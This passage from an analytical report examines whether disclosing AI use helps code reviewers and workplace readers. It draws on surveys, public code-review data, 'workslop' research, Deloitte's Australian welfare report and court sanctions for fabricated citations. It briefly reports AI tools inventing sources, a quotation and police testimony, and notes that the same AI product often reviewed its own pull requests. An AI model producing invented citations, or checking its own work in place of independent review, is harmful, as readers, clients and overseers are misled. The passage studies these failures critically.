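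The experiment also left out much of what worried the respondents. Participants who accepted a small revision didn't have to maintain it for the next five years, and they had no working relationship with its author. The reviewers who said they would block an AI-authored change when something remained uncertain were talking about real projects.

The most striking survey figure also applies only when the reviewer has run out of time and still can't verify something. If this happened in one review in ten, and an AI label raised blocking in those reviews by the full 24.5 percentage points, the overall blocking rate would rise by only about 2.5 points. With around 190 people per label, a simple comparison of acceptance rates would have a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so an experiment of this size could fail to detect the effect even if every respondent had described their behaviour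 accurately.

Some of them probably hadn't, though. Good reviewers are supposed to check carefully, so people may overstate how much checking they do, and claiming it in a survey takes no effort. People in the disclosure experiments also misjudged their own reactions, but they tended to err in the other direction.

The result from Tang and colleagues is easier to reconcile with the others because their participants already knew they had to find and repair mistakes, and the label gave them information about the likely mistakes. A person deciding whether to click "accept" may notice the same label and do nothing with it. Labels seem more likely to improve checking when checking is already the task, but this explanation is tentative because the study had only 28 participants.

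### What happens in real projects

Public records of code review show what people did without relying on their memories. But the records can't separate the effect of a label from the effect of the code, because people and AI agents submit different changes to different projects.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, summarises several of these studies. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review. When there was a review, automated agents did much of it, and the people involved were often steering the agent that wrote the code instead of independently checking its work.

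Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds might reflect caution, or the code might have needed more corrections. The two findings are compatible because projects differ. A programmer working alone may accept whatever her agent produces, while the maintainers of a widely used library may question every line from a stranger.

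The survey doesn't show how the average pull request on GitHub is handled. People who answer a long questionnaire about code review presumably care about it more than most, and the survey leaves out pull requests that nobody reviewed.

AI agents increasingly review code written by AI agents. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents, of which 8.8% had at least one review by an AI. The number with an AI review grew from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third. In most cases the same product wrote and reviewed the code, and Copilot did nearly all the AI reviews of its own pull requests. The study counted only reviews by AI, so people may also have reviewed some of these pull requests.

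A note that a pull request has passed review can therefore mislead in the same way as a footer, because readers may assume that a person reviewed it. AI reviews also seem less useful on average than human ones. In the conversations that Zhong and colleagues analysed, programmers adopted 16.6% of the changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by human reviewers. More than half of the AI suggestions they didn't adopt were either wrong or made unnecessary by a different fix from the programmer.

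### Projects that require disclosure

Some open-source projects now require contributors to disclose AI use. Hora and Robbes, in a study cited by Rahman and colleagues, looked for AI policies in the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found them in 118. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% (about 60 projects) required disclosure.

The policies seem to have had some effect. According to the same summary, Chen and colleagues found that after projects adopted explicit AI policies, contributors disclosed AI use more often and review discussions became richer. Code quality also differed. These are associations, and a project that writes an AI policy may also be improving its reviews in other ways.

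A rise in disclosures from a very low level doesn't show that most contributors comply, because most AI use could still be hidden. Footers can't show how much is hidden, because people can remove them. The projects that require a human to understand and take responsibility for a contribution can enforce that rule more easily than a disclosure rule. A maintainer can ask the contributor to explain a change, and a poor answer is a good reason to reject it, whoever wrote the code.

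Similarly, reviewers in the survey said they cared more about how a newcomer took part in the current review than about the reputation on her profile. Answers to questions about a change are harder to fake than a polished description of it, for the reason Wojtowicz and DeDeo give for valuing conversation. However, a contributor can also paste a reviewer's questions into a chatbot.

Reviewers may not make full use of this method. In the survey, 70.9% said they would ask a human author to clarify complicated logic, but only 50.0% would ask the person who had prompted an AI. Perhaps they expected a useless answer, but asking would tell them whether anyone understood the change, which many said they wanted to know.

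Stricter rules can also hurt honest newcomers. Rahman and colleagues describe a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, which estimated that the acceptance rate for changes from one-time contributors fell about 18% below what it would otherwise have been. The study also records the measures projects have taken to protect their reviewers' time. Some of the rejected changes were surely bad, but people with no record have less chance to show that theirs are good. Newcomers on Freelancer.com had the same problem once employers stopped relying on cover letters.

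Even so, maintainers have a reasonable case for these defences. A contributor can now produce a large change in minutes, but a reviewer still has to read it. Rahman and colleagues call the missing explanations, checks and ownership "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to do the work that the contributor skipped. Their respondents were willing to review an AI-authored change of manageable size if someone had tested it, could explain it and would still be around after the project accepted it.

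### From pull requests to email and reports

Checking is a code reviewer's job, and she can run the program, look up the history of every line and reject the change. The recipient of an email can't test it by running it, and usually reads it once without setting aside time to check it. If labels don't reliably make code reviewers more careful, they are unlikely to make ordinary readers check an email more closely.

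Reports are closer to code, because a manager can trace the figures in a project update to a spreadsheet or ask how the writer arrived at a delivery date. The lessons about responsibility should therefore apply to them fairly well. The manager learns almost nothing useful from "Sent using Claude", but if the sender writes "I checked these figures against the accounts, and the delivery date is my own estimate", she learns what the sender has done and what to ask about. The sender could be lying, but the claim is specific enough for the manager to test.

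The research on code is much less useful for understanding messages that people value for their sincerity. A reviewer wants to know whether the code works and who will fix it if it breaks. It makes little difference to her whether the contributor cared while writing it, but a friend reading an apology may want to know whether the writer cared.

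## Workplace surveys and cases: collaboration and accountability

Most writing at work, such as a report or a briefing note, is harder to check than a pull request but depends less on who wrote it than an apology does. Colleagues have to act on it, but they rarely have a code reviewer's time or tools for checking it. Many also don't know whether a model wrote it, because the sender didn't tell them.

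### How many workers hide their AI use

The largest survey on the subject is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The researchers asked employees who use AI how often they had engaged in each of a list of practices at work. In *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) give the sample as 32,352 workers in 47 countries and report that 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own.

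Both figures include people who answered "rarely". Without them, 42% had avoided revealing their AI use and 39% had presented AI content as their own. About 27% of employees never intentionally use AI at work, so the 61% amounts to roughly 45% of the whole workforce. The true figures could be higher, because people tend to understate behaviour that makes them look bad, even in anonymous surveys like this one.

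Those answers date from 2024, and a newer survey of 2,037 working Americans suggests that concealment has fallen. In *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. WalkMe, the software company that commissioned the survey, thinks workers have become more comfortable with AI. That doesn't necessarily mean they are more open about it, since someone who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of spellchecker can truthfully deny passing off its work as her own without having told anyone she uses it.

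Atlassian, which makes software for teams, found that about three in four American knowledge workers talk openly about their AI use with their manager and peers. This can be reconciled with the Melbourne figures, because a worker can tell everyone that she uses ChatGPT and still not mention it when she sends a particular report. The reader of that report needs to know whether she used it there.

### Judgement, rules and extra work

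Fear of judgement is the best-documented reason workers hide AI use, though mostly among the young. In a survey for the software company Slingshot, 45% of employees kept their AI use quiet. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports that 47% of workers aged 18 to 28 hid it for fear of being judged, and 44% because others might think they were cutting corners. Older workers most often said they saw no need to mention it. The survey had only 500 respondents, according to BriefGlance's *45% of Employees Conceal AI Use at Work, Citing Perception Fears*, so the figures for each age group are rough.

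Workers' fear of being judged for disclosing AI use seems justified. In an Atlassian experiment with nearly 1,000 knowledge workers, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. Some workers also judge themselves for using AI. Smith (2026) reports a survey by the company Employment Hero in which 42% of employees felt they were cheating when they used it.

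Unclear rules are a separate problem. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of those who used AI had used it at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and nearly one in five didn't know whether it did. An employee who is unsure can't easily ask, because asking suggests that she has been using it.

Rules alone don't seem to solve this. Behaviour such as putting company information into public AI tools was most common where employers had banned generative AI (67%) and least common where they had no policy (33%). Part of the gap may exist because employees without a policy have no rule to break. But when most employees ignore a ban, they have a strong reason to hide their AI use.

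The third possible reason is fear that managers will assign more work if they learn how quickly it got done, but the evidence for this is only indirect. Shadow AI Watch describes a survey by the résumé company Novorésumé in which 47% of AI users had finished tasks early and spent the remaining paid hours on personal activities, though only 13% did so regularly. These people have an obvious motive for secrecy, but they may keep quiet for other reasons.

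A manager who learns about the AI use might also conclude that she needs fewer people. Caldwell (2026), in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, cites a survey of 1,000 US employees in which 62.8% of those worried about layoffs had never told their manager that AI was doing the work. At companies that had already laid people off, the figure was 74.3%. But only 24% of employees in the Slingshot survey cited fears about job security.

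A clear policy could reassure people who are unsure of the rules, but it would do little for those who expect their colleagues to think them lazy, and it wouldn't help those who expect to lose their free afternoons.

### What workslop costs the recipient

Hidden AI use matters to colleagues mainly when the sender hasn't checked the result. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) coined the term "workslop" in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* for AI-generated work that seems finished but does little to move the job forward. Typical examples are slick slides, overlong reports and code without context. The sender saves time by leaving the thinking to the recipient.

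Researchers from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025. About 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and dealing with each instance took nearly two hours. According to The Decoder, about half of recipients saw the sender as less creative, capable or reliable afterwards, and 42% trusted the sender less. Nearly a third were less willing to work with that person again.

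*Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), a follow-up article, reports that 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they themselves sent colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. One in ten said this of at least half of it. Workers who trusted their team produced less workslop. The researchers say that trust "reduced" it, but a single survey can't show which one caused the other.

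The research paper *Workslop* gives similar figures. Among 962 desk workers, 38% had received workslop, which took up an average of 3.4 hours a month, and 52.7% had sent some. The figures are close enough that the paper probably uses much of the same data, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### How much of that time AI is responsible for

BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* puts the cost at $186 per employee per month and $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. These figures don't fit together as stated, because $186 a month for all 10,000 employees comes to $22 million a year. They do fit if the $186 applies only to the roughly 41% who receive workslop:

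10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12 ≈ $9.2 million

Even that figure includes time recipients would have spent on the work if the sender hadn't used AI. Alex Liebscher, one of the BetterUp researchers, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that the two hours were about 20 minutes more than recipients would have needed without it. On that basis, AI accounts for only about a sixth of the time, and the annual cost falls to around $1.5 million. A full accounting would also subtract the time senders saved, which could easily be more than 20 minutes per document.

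All these numbers come from people's memories and guesses. Respondents had to recall how long a frustrating task took and guess how long it would otherwise have taken. They also had to decide whether AI had produced the work, and most people are bad at recognising AI text. Some of them probably blamed AI for a bad report that a colleague had written without it, much as Amazon reviewers claimed that books published before ChatGPT were AI-written.

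BetterUp sells coaching for managers, so it also has a commercial interest in attributing workslop to poor management, though that explanation may be correct. An infographic from the company describes workslop as a leadership problem and adds, "That's what BetterUp is built for." BetterUp's chief executive wrote the follow-up article with two other people, and it calls workslop a failure of management.

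Other surveys also find that employees complain about low-quality AI work, but they are weaker evidence of how much time it takes to fix. Fair Play Talks reports a survey by Zety, a résumé company, in which two-thirds of employees said they spent up to six hours a week fixing such work. That range includes someone who spends ten minutes, and Zety has products to promote. None of these surveys timed anyone. The closest thing to a measurement comes from public code review records, in which AI-generated code needed more discussion.

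### What colleagues expect from the sender

The best new evidence on how recipients view AI-assisted work comes from Microsoft. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked 1,534 of the company's employees what they considered good and bad practice "when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches you". About 990 answered in their own words.

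| What the sender should do | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Read and verify the work before sending it | 63.6% |
| Understand it well enough to explain and answer for it | 21.8% |
| Say that AI was involved, and how much | 11.9% |
| Make a person accountable for checks that suit the stakes | 8.8% |
| Say what they checked and what remains uncertain | 4.8% |

Another 18.9% complained that AI had moved work from the sender to the recipient. This is independent evidence of the problem, from a company with a commercial interest in selling AI. The figure doesn't measure how often the problem occurs, because the question was about good and bad practice in general.

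Respondents mentioned checking more than five times as often as disclosure. Since they weren't choosing from a list, the 88% who didn't mention disclosure may still want it. Microsoft employees may also assume their colleagues use AI, which would make disclosure less informative. But 5.0% rejected special disclosure outright or thought not using AI was the real lapse. One said employees put their work through AI "because they tell me to".

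Even an honest disclosure can make things worse if it leaves the recipient to do the checking the sender skipped. Fourteen respondents objected to colleagues who send unchecked AI output with a warning to verify it, which one described as "subcontracting the work to ME".

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalises people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025.

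Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in the report. He told the Associated Press (2025) that the first to strike him was a nonexistent book attributed to a law professor he knew of, on a subject outside her field. The report also cited imaginary research papers and contained an invented quotation from a federal judge.

Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that it had agreed to Deloitte using specific AI tools to analyse computer code. It didn't know that Deloitte had also used AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte acknowledged that these uses had probably contributed to the errors. It also acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. Tania Rishniw, the employment department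 official in charge, complained that Deloitte's apology to her department for the errors never mentioned that AI had caused them.

Deloitte bore the responsibility as a firm. Rishniw demanded that it repay the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract, and CFO Dive confirmed that it did. The names of the Deloitte staff involved are hidden in the released letters, so the public doesn't know who, if anyone, was supposed to check the references.

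The corrected report discloses the use of AI for technical work, which caused no known problems, but not its use for citations, which probably caused the errors. Deloitte's letter listing the changes describes a new note about the tools the department had agreed to for the technical work, but the list doesn't mention the use of AI for citations.

If Deloitte had told the department in June that a model had completed the footnotes, an official might have looked some of them up before publication. A general statement that "AI was used in preparing this report" would have helped much less, because the department already knew that and had approved it. Labelling the invented quotation would not have made it accurate, so someone at Deloitte still needed to open the sources. Anyone who tried would have discovered that the book didn't exist.

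Rishniw gave the errors and the breach of Deloitte's disclosure policy as grounds for the refund. Disclosure would have removed only the second. The department and Deloitte both say the recommendations were unaffected. That may be right, but readers had good reason to wonder what else nobody had checked.

### Invented citations in court

Courts deal with the same failure more often and punish individuals for it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a brief cited legal authorities that AI had made up. The judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third was local counsel, who helps outside lawyers appear in a local court. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and the judge did not fine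 him.

The judge found against even the local counsel, who apparently hadn't written the brief or had much time to read it but was still one of the lawyers answerable for it.

When the court received the brief, it didn't know that nobody had checked whether the cases cited in it were real. Disclosing the use of AI might have prompted someone to look them up sooner, but it wouldn't have given the lawyers a defence, because they would have been admitting that they knew the risk and still didn't check. They could have prevented the episode by looking up each case before filing.

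Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) reports a July 2026 case in which the court sanctioned a lawyer and referred the matter for possible discipline, though it only suspected that AI was involved. The judges didn't have to establish which tool had produced the citations, because a lawyer may not cite cases that don't exist, whatever their source.

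Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal that included police testimony ChatGPT had invented. Such errors can also harm a client who never saw the brief and couldn't have judged it.

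### Disclosing the tool or vouching for the content

Institutions can require people to disclose every use of AI, or they can require a named person to vouch for the content, whatever tool produced it.

According to Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark*, some American judges require disclosure whenever AI helps prepare a filing. Others want lawyers to certify that they have independently verified any AI-generated material, authorities and factual claims. Others rely on Rule 11, a long-standing federal rule under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law.

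The case for disclosing every use of AI is that it lets the recipient decide how carefully to check the work. Disclosure also comes before any harm is done, while a promise to take responsibility often matters only afterwards. Clients may also care about the tool for reasons other than accuracy, such as where their confidential data goes. The Australian department had approved particular tools for particular work, and it could hardly check that Deloitte was keeping to that agreement without knowing which tools it was using.

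In practice, though, such a rule covers too much. If nearly everyone uses AI for something, nearly every document carries the notice, and readers can no longer use it to decide which ones to check. Compliance is also poor, so the disclosure penalty falls only on people who obey the rule. Authors in the medical journal, for example, seldom acknowledged AI use.

A vouching rule avoids most of these problems. Nobody has to decide whether autocomplete counts as AI, and a reader can test the claim by checking the content, without proving how the sender wrote it. The rule also makes checking the job of the sender, who knows where the figures came from, whereas ten recipients would each have to find out.

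However, the lawyers in these cases were already vouching for their filings, and Deloitte put its name on the report. A signature takes no more effort than a disclosure. The prospect of punishment keeps it honest, as with Marsili's sparrows, but somebody has to find the error first. Rudge happened to know the literature, and opposing lawyers are paid to look for mistakes, but most office reports have no such reader.

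Vouching also works badly against workslop, because a sender can truthfully promise that every statement in a 12-page memo is correct even if the memo contains nothing useful. Nobody can sanction him for it, so his colleagues can only trust him less next time.

The promise therefore has to be specific. "I take responsibility for this report" is weaker than "I opened every source in the reference list". The exception for reviewed text in the EU's labelling law is meant to reflect this difference. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises that the reviewer must examine the substance and have real judgement over it, that a grammar check doesn't count, and that publishers should be able to document the review.

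Some publishers combine the two rules. Lichtenberg's article in Fortune ends with a note that journalists used generative AI as a research tool and that an editor verified the information before publication. This is better than either rule alone, because readers learn what the AI did and that a person checked it. However, the note doesn't name the editor. It also records a later change to clarify the source of one survey finding, so the editor's check didn't catch everything.

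For most documents at work, vouching for the content seems a better default than disclosing AI use. Disclosure is worth adding when it would change what the recipient does, as it might have with Deloitte's footnotes, or when a client has a say over the tools. Choudhuri and colleagues propose attaching a short summary that states who is accountable, what AI contributed, who checked what, and which questions remain open. That would be excessive for a two-line email but very little trouble for an A$440,000 report.

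### A watermark on a proofread brief

Watermarks make the choice between the two rules more urgent. Holland & Hart warn that Claude's watermark "signals processing, not authorship". A lawyer who writes a brief herself and has Claude improve the style may end up with the same kind of mark as one who has Claude write everything. She may not even know that she used Claude, because some legal software runs on it. (A light proofread usually wouldn't leave a detectable mark.)

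Suppose a judge requires disclosure of every use of AI and checks filings for an AI watermark. A lawyer who polished her own careful brief with a watermarked model and forgot to mention it would look as though she hid something. Another lawyer could have an unmarked model write his brief, not check the citations and say nothing, and his brief would pass even though his omission is more dangerous.

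A rule that requires lawyers to verify their authorities reverses the result. The first lawyer's citations are real, so the watermark doesn't matter, while the second lawyer would be caught when someone looked up his cases. A court could still use watermarks to choose which filings to examine first, but it would have to check the filings themselves. Holland & Hart advises lawyers to keep records of how they used AI, which would help the first lawyer explain herself, though she would have less to explain under the verification rule.

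### Messages that nobody can vouch for

Vouching for a text does little to satisfy a recipient who wanted the sender's attention. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock describe an employee who noticed that her performance review didn't sound like her manager and repeated material from her self-evaluation. The manager could have vouched for every sentence, since the employee had supplied much of the content, but the employee still felt "unvalued and unappreciated" and gave up hope of promotion.

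Of the Microsoft employees, 5.9% objected to colleagues who delegate personal communication to AI or use it to profile or rank co-workers without their knowledge. One mentioned retirement notes, in which the sender's attention is part of the message. Disclosure would be honest in such cases, but it would confirm the recipient's fear. The manager would have done better to spend half an hour writing the review, or to talk to the employee and write down what they agreed on.
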